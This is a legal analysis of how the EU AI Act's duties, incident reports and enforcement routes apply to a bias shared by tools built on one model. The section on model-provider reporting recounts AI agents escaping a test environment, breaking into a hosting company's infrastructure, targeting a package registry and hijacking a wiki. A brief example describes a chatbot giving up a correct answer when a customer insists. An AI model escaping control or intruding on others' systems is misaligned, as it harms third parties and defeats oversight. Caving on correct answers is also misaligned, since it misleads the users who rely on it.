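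Some of this agreement is fair, because good models should agree about who is qualified. Bone and colleagues found that the share of candidates whom at least nine of their ten models tended to reject rose from 5.6 per cent before post-training to 17.3 per cent after it. They attribute most of the rise to better judgement of qualifications. But 20.1 per cent of the older candidates fell into this group, compared with 14.5 per cent of the younger ones. Neither experiment tested commercial hiring tools, whose makers add instructions and data that may make the tools' errors less alike.

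### Why one authority may see only one case

Suppose an Italian and a Polish firm also sell hiring tools built on the American company's model, each in its own country. Any applicants who complain will do so to their own country's authority. The Portuguese authority then has a file on a Portuguese tool and cannot tell from it that the Italian and Polish tools have the same problem.

The authorities may not even know that the tools share a model. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no public statement linking the two. An authority with only a few complaints is unlikely to notice such a connection, since even researchers with full sets of answers could only suspect one.

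A single employer may also have too few records to reveal the flaw. In the experiment by Bone and colleagues, the disadvantage for older candidates ranged from 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points across the ten post-trained models. If about half of all candidates succeed, the usual formula for sample size implies that an authority would need about 240 candidates in each age group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the largest gap, and about 27,000 for the same chance of detecting the smallest. Few employers have that many applicants for comparable jobs.

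An authority that can run the tool itself doesn't have this problem, since it can invent as many applications as it needs. Bone and colleagues asked each version of each model 121,600 questions. They argue that individual firms can hardly detect shared biases and that central regulators should run standard tests across firms. A national authority could run such a test on the tools sold in its country, but it would have no reason to unless it already suspected a common fault.

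### The two sets of duties

Once investigators have some idea of the cause, they match it to a duty. The Act has two main sets of duties, one for models and one for high-risk systems. The model duties are much more demanding for models with systemic risk.

| Provision | Who must comply | Main requirements | Effect on the career-break flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models | Technical documentation; information for companies that build on the model; a copyright policy; a public summary of training content | The provider must explain the model's limitations but need not look for this one or repair it |
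| Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Model evaluation; assessing and reducing systemic risks; reporting serious incidents; cybersecurity | Helps only if the flaw counts as a systemic risk |
| Articles 9 to 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Risk management; data quality; documentation; record-keeping; instructions for users; human oversight; accuracy and robustness | The provider must look for discrimination and reduce it |

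Article 53 sets duties to provide information. The documentation for authorities must describe, "where applicable", the methods used to detect identifiable biases, but this doesn't require the company to use any. The information for builders must give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do. The American company might breach this duty if it knew about the career-break problem and left it out. But if it never looked for the problem, its documentation could be complete even though the model is unfair.

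Article 55 goes further, but it is doubtful whether it covers hiring bias. The Act defines systemic risk partly by scale, and a flaw that shuts the same people out of jobs across Europe could be large enough to qualify. But the risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and Yahia and colleagues found stereotypes in models with only a billion parameters. The EU's voluntary code of practice adds to this doubt. It names four risks that providers must always assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also consider whether there are others, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have considerable freedom to decide.

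The problem falls most naturally under the high-risk rules. In the recitals to the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union list bias and "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that these rules address. The Portuguese firm therefore cannot defend itself by blaming the model. A career break itself is not a protected characteristic, but women take more of them than men, so marking people down for career breaks could amount to indirect sex discrimination.

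Even here, it is unclear who must answer for a model's training data. Article 10 sets quality standards for training, validation and testing data in systems that "make use of techniques involving the training of AI models". For other systems, the standards cover only the testing data. The hiring tool contains a trained model, so on one reading the Portuguese firm must answer for the American company's training data, which it has never seen. On another reading, a firm that does no training answers only for the data it tests with, and no company has to check the pre-training data for bias. The amendment reworded Article 10 but did not settle which reading is correct.

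### Failures that breach neither set

The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union gave an example of a harmful system outside the high-risk rules when they justified the optional bias checks that the 2026 amendment allows. They wrote that bias in tools that assess applications for public permits and licences can restrict people's rights or keep certain groups from public services.

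Suppose a town ranks applications for market stalls with a tool built on the American company's model, and the tool marks down people with gaps in their trading history. If the model's documentation is accurate and the model is too small to pose systemic risk, the American company has met Article 53, and Article 55 does not apply to it. If the town's use is not on the high-risk list, Articles 9 to 15 do not apply to the tool's maker. As Gardhouse and colleagues point out, most of the Act's substantive duties for systems begin only with the high-risk label. The stallholders have then suffered the same harm as the job applicants, from the same flaw, but no company has breached either set of duties.

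An unreliable system can likewise fail its users without breaching the Act. A chatbot that advises consumers on refunds may abandon a correct answer as soon as a customer sounds sure of a wrong one. Its provider must tell people they are dealing with a machine, but the Act sets no minimum accuracy for an ordinary advice service. Other laws, including data protection, equality and consumer law, may still help in both examples, and victims may be able to sue.

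A product can also fall outside the high-risk category even though its use is on the list. Under Article 6(3), a provider may conclude that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work. The provider must document this assessment before the system goes on the market, and authorities can ask to see it. A listed tool that profiles people is always high-risk, so the ranking tool would not qualify for this exemption. The provider of a tool that only condensed each application into a paragraph might claim it, even though the model could still leave out an applicant's best qualification.

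### The contract between the two companies

Article 25(4) is meant to connect the two sets of duties. The provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies part of it must sign a written agreement specifying the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The 2024 text covered suppliers of AI systems, tools, services, components and processes. The 2026 amendment added "AI model" to that list, which removed any doubt that the American company must sign.

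The amendment also rewrote Article 25(2), which applies when one company turns another's AI system into a high-risk one, for example by selling a general chatbot as a hiring tool. The original provider must now supply enough documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. It is exempt from these duties if it has clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the terms of use may be enough to do this.

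The hiring tool falls under Article 25(4) because the Portuguese firm bought access to a model rather than a finished system. That paragraph has no such opt-out, but it doesn't list failure modes or testing access. The firm therefore has to persuade a much larger supplier that it needs them, and the supplier could instead forbid high-risk uses in its licence.

The exception for free and open-source components does not cover general-purpose models, so the developer of an open-weight model apparently needs a written agreement with every firm that builds a high-risk system on it, even though firms can download the model without contacting the developer. Article 53 also exempts many of these developers from supplying documentation, so the agreement required by Article 25 could oblige them to supply documentation that Article 53 does not require.

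Article 99(4) did not originally list Article 25, but since the amendment a breach of either paragraph can lead to a fine under it. The maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, and now for slightly larger ones, it is whichever is lower. Only the AI Office can enforce the chapter on models, but Article 25 is in the chapter on high-risk systems, so a national authority could argue that it may fine the American company for refusing a proper agreement.

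However, this duty does not apply yet, because Article 25 is among the high-risk rules that lawmakers postponed. It may never apply to tools already on sale when those rules take effect.

The agreement also has limits. It must reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which is not very advanced for tracing bias. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the research, describes the source and impact of biases in training data, models and applications as "poorly understood". Above all, the agreement is meant to help the system provider comply, and it does not oblige the American company to repair the model for everyone else.

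### Does the system provider's responsibility close the gap?

Holding the system provider responsible for everything its product does could be enough. A carmaker is responsible for faulty brakes even if it bought them from a supplier, and an inspector need not work out which factory caused the fault. Similarly, an authority could test the hiring tool with paired applications and order the Portuguese firm to stop the unfair ranking, whatever its cause. The firm chose the model, earns money from the tool and can take it off the market.

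The firm can also do more to reduce bias than it might admit. In the experiment by Bone and colleagues, the graduation year was the only deliberate signal of age, so a tool that deleted that line would have removed most or all of the age bias without changing the model. Career breaks are harder to delete because the dates that reveal them also show how much experience a person has, but the tool could extract the total years of experience and pass on that figure instead of the dates. The firm could also fine-tune the model or look for a better one.

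However, a firm can correct only the flaws it finds. Career breaks are one of many details that might affect a ranking, and the firm cannot search the training data for the others. Repairs can also have side effects. When Yahia and colleagues compared models trained with and without text from Reddit, leaving it out reduced gender bias on both of their tests, but racial bias rose on one test and fell on the other. Two reasonable tests of a model may therefore give conflicting results about whether a repair has helped, a bigger obstacle than a carmaker faces in measuring whether brakes work.

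Changing suppliers may achieve little, because eight of the ten model families that Bone and colleagues tested shifted against older candidates after post-training, and the better models make the most similar errors. A supplier may also update its model after the firm has finished testing. Gardhouse and colleagues call the wider difficulty a "many-hands problem" because responsibility is spread over several companies. Rules that rely on one company telling another what it knows do not fully solve it, and they expect AI agents to make the imbalance of information worse.

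Responsibility therefore works best where a use is high-risk and the authority knows what to test for. In the hiring case, the Portuguese firm could obey an order by passing on only total years of experience, which would make its shortlists fairer. But the model would not change, so the Italian and Polish tools would keep marking down career breaks until their own authorities noticed. The town could also keep ranking its stallholders with the same flaw without any company breaching these duties.

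## How information about a model reaches a national authority

A national authority has to learn that the hiring tool is unfair before it can have the tool corrected, and it needs information about the underlying model before it can deal with the cause. Companies report failures to national authorities or to the AI Office. Information about the model has to come from the AI Office, which is the only authority with power over the model's provider.

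### Incident reports from system providers

Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The definition in Osborne Clarke's text of the Act covers malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It also covers breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, such as unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool.

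The system's provider must report as soon as it finds a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, and it may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause until it has told the authorities. This last rule does not bind the model's provider, so the American company may retire the version of the model that the Portuguese firm's tool was using, even while the firm preserves the tool itself.

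If the rejected applicants are in Spain, the firm reports to the Spanish authority, which must take appropriate measures within seven days and notify the Commission immediately. The Portuguese authority gets no report unless an incident has also occurred in Portugal. The Commission is therefore the one place where reports about different products come together. If the Portuguese, Italian and Polish tools all mark applicants down for career breaks, the Commission should eventually receive a notice about each. But Article 73 does not require a report to name the model inside the product. Article 79 requires supply chain details, but only when an authority notifies others that it has provisionally restricted a system. Unless the reporting form asks for the model's name, the AI Office could hold all three notices and have no reason to connect them.

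A firm may also fail to recognise bias as an incident. The Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). According to a law firm's summary, Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*, the draft counts misclassifications and unexpected behaviour as possible incidents, and a skewed ranking could be either. But Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* criticises the draft for assuming single failures with a single cause, and so missing harms that build up. The article mainly concerns AI systems that interact with each other, but the criticism also fits the hiring tool, whose bias shows only across many applications.

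For medical devices, and for listed high-risk systems whose providers have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, Article 73 of the AI Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example from finance. If a flaw in a model caused a diagnostic device to miss tumours, the manufacturer would report the injuries under medical device law, to officials who may have no reason to ask about the model.

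### Incident reports from model providers

Article 55 separately requires providers of models with systemic risk, but not other model providers, to report serious incidents "to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national competent authorities", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Act does not explain when a report to a national authority is appropriate. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover these reports, as A&O Shearman notes. The Commission published a separate template for them in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. One failure could therefore lead to two reports, on different forms, to different authorities.

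The Act's definition of a serious incident applies to AI systems, and lawmakers did not adapt it when they added the rules for models. In LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch explain that this leaves it unclear whether many cyberattacks by AI models count, because "property" in the definition seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines address this by counting serious cybersecurity breaches as incidents, but they do not bind companies or courts. The definition already covers discrimination, because it includes breaches of fundamental rights. In the hiring case, however, the American company may never hear of the bias, because it deals with software firms and not with job applicants.

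The incidents that tested Article 55 in 2026 involved AI agents rather than biased products, but they show that reporting depends heavily on what a company notices and how it interprets the rule. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported this to the AI Office, but whether it had to is disputed. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the incident probably fell outside the reporting rules because the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. LawAI disagrees, partly because one of the models was released to the public while the incident was under way.

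Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) cites a Commission spokesperson as saying that OpenAI filed no formal report after its agents targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, in May. The spokesperson added that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Independent researchers had brought the incident to light. Outside researchers also discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki and posted about 18,000 messages there. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says the Commission confirmed receiving a report, while Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Neither article mentions a report to a German or any other national authority.

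The AI Office can request information without waiting for a report. In October 2026 it sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews. But the Office already knew about the incidents behind those requests, and it cannot ask about a bias that no one has noticed.

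### Incidents in systems that the AI Office supervises

The July 2026 amendment created another route for information about high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises. Under Article 75(1a), providers of these systems report serious incidents to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The AI Office must promptly pass the relevant information to the authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is based.

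Suppose the American company sells its own hiring tool to the Spanish employer and has its legal representative in Ireland. The AI Office must inform the Irish authority, but Article 75(1a) does not require it to inform the Spanish one, even though the rejected applicants are in Spain and the Spanish authority supervises the employer. For the Portuguese firm's tool, the Spanish authority receives the report, but the authority in Portugal, the provider's home country, may not be informed.

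The Spanish authority could still find out in other ways. Article 26(5) requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider and then the authorities, so the employer should tell the Spanish authority if it notices the problem. The text in ai-act-law.eu's *Market surveillance and control of AI systems and mutual assistance* shows that most of Article 73 also applies to the AI Office, including the duty to inform national bodies that protect fundamental rights when an incident involves a breach of those rights. It would make most sense to inform the bodies in the country where the harm occurred, in which case Spain's equality body might hear of the incident before the country's market surveillance authority does. If the AI Office brings in outside experts or national investigators to help monitor the system, it must share what they find with the relevant national authorities.

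The AI Office is also free to tell the Spanish authority on its own initiative, and probably would if the case were serious. But if the employer has noticed nothing, the authority depends on the AI Office choosing to do so.

### Asking the AI Office about a model

Under Article 75(3), a national authority can send the AI Office a reasoned request for information about a general-purpose model if it cannot finish investigating a high-risk system without that information and has already made "all appropriate efforts" to get it. The AI Office must then supply the relevant information without delay, and within 30 days at most.

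The Act does not define "all appropriate efforts", but an authority would presumably have to use its own powers first. Article 74 gives it full access to the provider's documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system. The authority can see source code only if this is necessary to assess compliance and other checks have not settled the matter. It can obtain from the Portuguese firm only what the firm has, which does not include the American company's training data. The authority might then tell the firm to ask its supplier under their contract, or write to the American company itself. A supplier can answer slowly or incompletely without refusing, and the 30 days do not begin until the authority makes its request.

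The AI Office also decides what to hand over. It must supply information that it "considers to be relevant" to whether the high-risk system complies with the Act, but an investigator might want to know more than that. For example, the authority may want to find out whether the bias came from post-training, so that it can warn other countries about the model. The AI Office could reply that the cause does not affect whether the tool's ranking is lawful. It is also unsettled whether Article 10 makes the Portuguese firm answerable for the data used in pre-training. If it does not, the AI Office could treat those data as irrelevant to the firm's compliance. Article 75(3) provides no way to challenge such a decision.

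The AI Office may not have the information either, since the Act does not oblige the American company to test its model for this bias. Article 75(3) uses a procedure that the EU's general market surveillance regulation sets out for requests between national authorities. Under that procedure, an authority that receives a request must investigate to obtain any information it lacks. It may refuse in justified cases, for example because answering would substantially impair its own work. If the same rules apply here with only minor changes, and the AI Office has no information on career breaks, it would have to question the American company or test the model. That is a lot to do in 30 days, and an understaffed office might have grounds to refuse.

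### Investigations that do not qualify

National authorities cannot yet use Article 75(3) for hiring tools. The postponement that the European Parliament and Council of the European Union describe in the amendment's recitals does not cover Articles 73 and 75. But the classification rules do not apply to hiring tools until December 2027, and until then no hiring tool counts as a high-risk system that a company could report on or an authority could ask about.

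This result is odd because none of the lawmakers' reasons for the delay justifies preventing an authority from asking the AI Office about a model once that authority is ready. But the wording leaves little room for another reading.

Older tools that remain exempt from the high-risk requirements may cause a further problem. If an authority asks about the model inside such a tool after December 2027, the AI Office might answer that little or no information about the model is relevant to compliance, because so few requirements apply to the tool.

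Article 75(3) gives a national authority a right to information only when it is investigating a high-risk system. If a town ranks applicants for market stalls with a tool outside the high-risk list, the authority investigating the tool has no such right, however unfair the ranking is.

The same problem affects bans that authorities can already enforce. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned systems that foreseeably produce intimate images of real people without their consent, if the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate precautions. The recitals list data cleaning and refusal training among the possible precautions, and the developer of the underlying model may be the only company that knows whether it took them. An authority investigating an image app built on another company's model would want to know this, but Article 75(3) does not apply unless the app is high-risk. The authority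 can test the app, question its provider and ask the AI Office to use its powers over the model provider, but the AI Office has no deadline for supplying the facts.

### Limits on sharing and reuse

Article 78 obliges the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, source code, investigations and security interests, but it expressly leaves their exchange of information and warnings intact. The AI Office can therefore give the Portuguese authority confidential documents about the American model. The authority cannot then disclose the trade secrets in them, either publicly or to rejected applicants who want to sue.

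Stricter rules apply to policing, migration and border control, where authorities may not exchange sensitive operational data. In every sector, authorities may request only strictly necessary data and must delete it once they no longer need it for the original purpose. A Portuguese authority might therefore close its case and delete a model's documentation a year before the first complaint arrives in Poland.

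The limits on reuse can be a bigger obstacle than confidentiality. Under Article 75a(8), information that the AI Office collects in its investigations of AI systems may be used only for the purposes of the AI Act. If the AI Office investigates the American company's own hiring tool and finds that the tool disadvantages women, it can use that finding against the company under the AI Act, but apparently no authority can use the same evidence to enforce equality or data protection law. This restriction does not cover what the AI Office learns about models through its separate powers over model providers.

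For AI systems in very large online platforms, authorities can reuse evidence between the AI Act and the Digital Services Act only if the company agrees. This condition comes from a recital. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that a recital is not binding on its own, but authorities and courts use it to interpret the articles. The same recital calls for regular exchanges of views between the authorities that enforce the two laws, so an official could learn from a colleague that a platform has useful evidence and still have to ask the platform for it again.

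There are good reasons to limit how authorities share and reuse this information. Training methods are valuable, and each additional authority that holds them increases the risk of a leak. A leak about a model's dangerous capabilities could also harm the public. Companies are likely to disclose more if they trust the authorities to keep it confidential. Limits on reuse also protect companies' rights of defence. When the AI Office requests information about a system, it must state the legal basis and the purpose, so that the company knows what it may be accused of. This requirement would offer little protection if authorities could use the answers in a case under another law, with different penalties.

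Those who supply information may need protection too. The AI Office must give a company under investigation access to the case file, on terms that protect business secrets, though not to the Office's correspondence with national authorities. The non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) supports these arrangements but asks for stronger protection for third parties who provide information. The Portuguese firm, for example, might hesitate to give evidence against a supplier that it cannot easily replace.

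Protecting trade secrets justifies controlling who sees the information, which Article 78 already does. It is a weaker reason to stop another authority with similar duties of secrecy from using evidence the EU already holds. Protecting a company's rights of defence is a stronger reason, but the company could also defend itself if the authorities told it about the new use and let it respond.

### Equality and data protection bodies

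Under Article 77, national bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, can obtain any information or documentation that the market surveillance authority holds under the Act on the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, if they need it for their own work. Where necessary, the market surveillance authority must request documents from the provider or deployer on behalf of these bodies. If the documents do not show whether there has been a breach, the body can ask the authority to organise a test of the system.

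Since the amendment, these requests go through the market surveillance authority. The bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question companies directly, so a data protection authority investigating the hiring tool does not depend on Article 77, though an equality body with weaker powers might. The equality body also has no clear way to get information about the model, because Article 75(3) lets a market surveillance authority ask the AI Office for information to finish its own investigation under the AI Act but does not mention requests on behalf of another body. If the market surveillance authority has no investigation open, the equality body may be able to get the Portuguese firm's documents but not the American company's.

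The Act also does not make clear how Article 77 fits with the limit on reuse. If the AI Office supervises the hiring tool, an equality body could argue that the Office has the responsibilities of a market surveillance authority and must share its file. The American company could reply that an equality case is not a purpose of the AI Act.

### The hiring tool in 2028

Suppose the Portuguese firm launches a new version of its tool in January 2028, so the high-risk rules apply in full, and the Spanish employer starts using it. The information then has to pass through several parties.

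| What has to happen | Where the information can stop |
|---|---|
| The firm or the employer notices the bias | Neither has enough comparable applications to see a pattern |
| The firm reports to the Spanish authority | The firm does not regard a skewed ranking as a serious incident |
| The Spanish authority notifies the Commission | The notice does not name the model, so the AI Office cannot link it to the Italian and Polish tools |
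| The American company reports to the AI Office | The model has no systemic risk, or the company has not heard of the bias |
| The Spanish authority looks for the cause | The firm has no training data for the model, and the American company has retired the version it used |
| The Spanish authority asks the AI Office for information | The AI Office finds that the authority has not tried hard enough, or considers the information irrelevant |
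| The Spanish authority warns Italy and Poland | It knows what is wrong with the Portuguese tool but not whether the model is the cause |
| The Spanish equality body asks for the file | The file contains the firm's documents but nothing about the model |

If nothing goes wrong, the Spanish authority should receive the firm's report within 15 days of the firm learning of the incident, and the AI Office's answer within 30 days of asking for it. No time limit applies to the stage in between, when the authority has to try every other way of getting the information.

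## How a national authority can act, alone or through the AI Office

Once the Spanish authority knows that the hiring tool ranks applicants unfairly, it can act against the tool and ask the AI Office to act against the model. Acting against the tool is quicker, and several steps have deadlines, but it leaves the model unchanged. Only the AI Office can enforce the model provider's duties, and a national authority cannot make it do so.

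### Orders against the tool

The European Commission's *Article 79* requires a national authority to evaluate an AI system if it has sufficient reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. If the evaluation uncovers a breach of the Act, the authority must order the company to correct the system, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The authority sets the deadline, which can be no longer than 15 working days. The EU's general market surveillance regulation normally gives the company at least ten working days to respond before the authority issues an order.

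For the version of the tool that goes on sale in January 2028, a test with paired applications could be enough, without the authority having to trace the flaw to the model. Three weeks is too short to retrain a model or test a new one properly, so the firm would probably switch off the ranking or stop passing employment dates to the model. The firm must then correct the tool everywhere it sells it in the EU, so a Spanish order would also help applicants in Portugal.

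If the firm does not comply, the Spanish authority must restrict or ban the tool in Spain and notify the Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object. If no one does, the measure counts as justified, and the other authorities must restrict the tool in their own markets. If another authority objects, or the Commission thinks the measure breaks EU law, the Commission must decide whether the measure is justified within six months of the Spanish notification, according to the text of Article 81 on ai-act-law.eu. If it is, every member state must restrict the tool, and if not, Spain must lift the measure. For practices that the Act bans outright, the periods are 30 days for objections and 60 days for the decision.

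If a provider declares that its product is not high-risk and the authority disagrees, Article 80 lets the authority reassess the product and require the provider to meet the high-risk rules. This might happen with a tool that summarises job applications but leaves out important qualifications. Under Article 82, the authority can order a company to remove the risk from a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. For high-risk systems, this partly fills the gap left by missing duties. The Commission also reviews these orders, but Article 82 sets no time limit for its decision.

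Article 82 does not cover the town's tool for ranking market stallholders, because the tool is not high-risk. Article 79 refers to AI systems in general, but a recital reproduced by Springlex, an unofficial online copy of the Act, describes a narrower procedure for high-risk systems, prohibited systems, and systems that pose a risk and break the transparency rules. Even if an authority read Article 79 more broadly, it would have few requirements to assess the town's tool against.

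### Why the flaw stays in other products

An order under Article 79 applies to one company's system, so it can cover every copy of the Portuguese tool in Europe but not the Italian and Polish tools built on the same model. Those tools have different instructions and data, so the Italian and Polish authorities would have to do their own evaluations before ordering a correction. Meanwhile, a Spanish employer that gives up the Portuguese tool might switch to the Italian one and get the same bias.

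Other authorities may also learn less when a company cooperates. If the Portuguese firm corrects its tool on time, the Spanish authority has to tell the other countries only what its evaluation found and what it ordered, not the supply chain details that a restriction would require. It could name the model voluntarily, which might be the most useful thing it could do for applicants elsewhere.

### Asking the AI Office to act

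Article 88(2), as activeMind.legal reproduces it, lets a national authority ask the Commission to use its powers over model providers where this is "necessary and proportionate" to help the authority do its own work. The authority can ask for action against the American company, not just for information about its model. The AI Office must answer an information request within 30 days, but a request for action has no deadline, and Article 88 does not require the Commission to reply or to give reasons for refusing.

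National authorities have a stronger right when they suspect a breach involving an AI system that the AI Office supervises. Under Article 75(2a), in the text from ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75 AI Act*, they can ask the AI Office to use its powers. The request must name the company, describe the facts and the suspected infringement, and explain the suspicion. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and, within four months, either announce that it will use its powers or explain why it will not. If it goes ahead, it must keep the requesting country informed of major developments and the outcome.

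The Portuguese firm's tool does not qualify, because the AI Office does not supervise it. If the American company had made both the model and the tool, the Spanish authority could demand an answer within four months. Since it made only the model, the authority can still ask for action but has no right to an answer under the Act. The stronger procedure is therefore available only where one authority already supervises both products.

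Requests under Article 75(2a) must also go through the country's single point of contact, which some member states had not named by March 2026. Article 75a(2) of the amendment by the European Parliament and Council of the European Union lets an authority with "reason to suspect" a breach write to the AI Office, and does not mention the contact point. However, it does not repeat the four-month limit, so an authority using it might wait longer for an answer.

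### Other routes to the AI Office

National authorities can also involve the AI Office through the joint evaluations that Article 75(2) requires for chatbots and other general-purpose systems. They must inform the other national authorities and the AI Board, where member states coordinate their work on the Act. Joint evaluations matter most for chatbots built on another company's model, which national authorities would otherwise supervise alone. Article 75(2) does not cover tools made only for hiring, and it does not set a deadline or specify who leads the evaluation.

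The Portuguese firm could complain directly to the AI Office. Article 89(2) gives companies that build on a model the right to complain that its provider has breached Articles 53 to 55. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) asks them to show that they qualify, give reasons and supply enough information for an assessment. They may write in any official EU language but may not remain anonymous, which could deter a firm that depends on the American company's model. The page promises a reference number and confidential treatment but does not say when complainants will receive an answer.

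Under the procedural rules for model cases, if a firm's complaint leads the Commission to open proceedings, the Commission must let the firm give its views before deciding to close them. The article that grants this right does not extend it to a national authority whose request prompted the case.

Rejected applicants can complain to a national authority under Article 85, but it is unclear whether they can complain about a model as well as a system. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the article may allow this, and the authority could then pass the matter on to the AI Office through Article 88(2). However, the authority would only have to take the complaint into account.

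The last route is through the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises on enforcement. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of the members to support an alert. The AI Office must then decide within two weeks whether to use its powers over the model's provider.

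A national authority cannot issue an alert, but it can ask the panel to help with an investigation. The AI Office decides on such requests within two weeks and must give reasons if it refuses. The two weeks start only once a request or alert is complete, so a query from the AI Office can prolong the wait. If the AI Office agrees to a request, the Commission appoints a rapporteur and two other experts. If these experts find the same flaw in several countries' hiring tools, they could propose an alert to their colleagues.

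### What the AI Office can do to the two kinds of provider

The AI Office has different powers over model providers and over the system providers it supervises.

| | Model provider | Provider of an AI system under the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out | Request information; evaluate the model | Request information; order access to the system; order the company to keep data |
| Inspections | No express power to enter premises | Enter premises, copy records, question staff, seal rooms |
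| Remedies | Compliance with Articles 53 and 54; reduction of systemic risk; restriction, withdrawal or recall | Any measure needed to comply with the Act; restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Fines | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same for most breaches by large companies |
| Daily penalties | No express power | Up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover |

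An investigation of a model usually begins with a request to the provider for information. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires each request to state its legal basis and purpose and set a period for the reply. The AI Office can evaluate the model if the answers do not show whether the provider complies, or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to demand the model's parameters, its source code and access to the computers that run it. The Commission can ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have, or more, and can make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. These rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. With this access,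 the AI Office's experts could look inside the American model for the source of the career-break preference, which the Spanish authority cannot do. But the evaluation would have to address the provider's compliance or systemic risk, so a national authority's wish to know why a hiring tool is biased would not be enough to justify it.

Remedies are a greater problem. The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three kinds of measure. The Commission may ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and the appointment of an EU representative. It may ask the provider to take steps to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk at EU level. It may also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores such a request can be fined. None of these measures clearly lets the Commission order a provider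 to fix biased rankings that do not amount to a systemic risk. The Commission could instead threaten to remove the model from the market, but it would struggle to justify stopping every product built on the model because of a flaw in how the model ranks job applications.

Documentation may be the more realistic remedy. The American company may be able to leave out a bias it never looked for, but Article 53 also requires it to keep its information for builders up to date. Once a Spanish test has shown that the model is the source of the bias and the AI Office has told the company, the company would find it much harder to defend leaving it out. The AI Office could then require the company to warn every firm that builds on the model, including the Italian and Polish firms, which have their own duty to reduce discrimination in their tools. This remedy would not apply to a free and open-source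 model without systemic risk, because its provider does not have to give builders this information.

Before the Commission fines a model provider, it must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The European Commission's *Article 101* also requires it to find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures before opening proceedings, including a ban on placing the model on the market. These measures require a risk of serious damage and evidence that appears to show an infringement, so they are of little use against a harmful flaw that breaches no duty.

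The AI Office could do more if the American company sold the hiring tool itself. Under Articles 75a to 75c, the Office could order the company to preserve its data, including records of the model version the tool used, and then to make the tool comply with the high-risk rules. The company might instead offer commitments, and the Office could make these binding and reopen the case if the company broke them. Alternatively, the company could correct its own tool with a filter or new instructions and keep selling the unchanged model to other firms.

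### A timeline for the hiring tool

The table covers a case that begins when the Portuguese firm learns of a serious incident in 2028. In this hypothetical case, the Spanish authority asks the AI Office for information, and the firm then refuses to correct the tool.

| Case | Step | Longest time the rules allow |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Firm reports to the Spanish authority | 15 days |
| Tool | Spanish authority takes its first measures | 7 days |
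| Tool | Spanish authority tries to obtain information about the model itself | No limit |
| Tool | AI Office answers the request for information | 30 days |
| Tool | Spanish authority finishes its evaluation and hears the firm | No limit |
| Tool | Firm has to correct or withdraw the tool | 15 working days |
| Tool | Spanish authority restricts the tool in Spain | No fixed limit |
| Tool | Other countries or the Commission object | 3 months from the Spanish notification |
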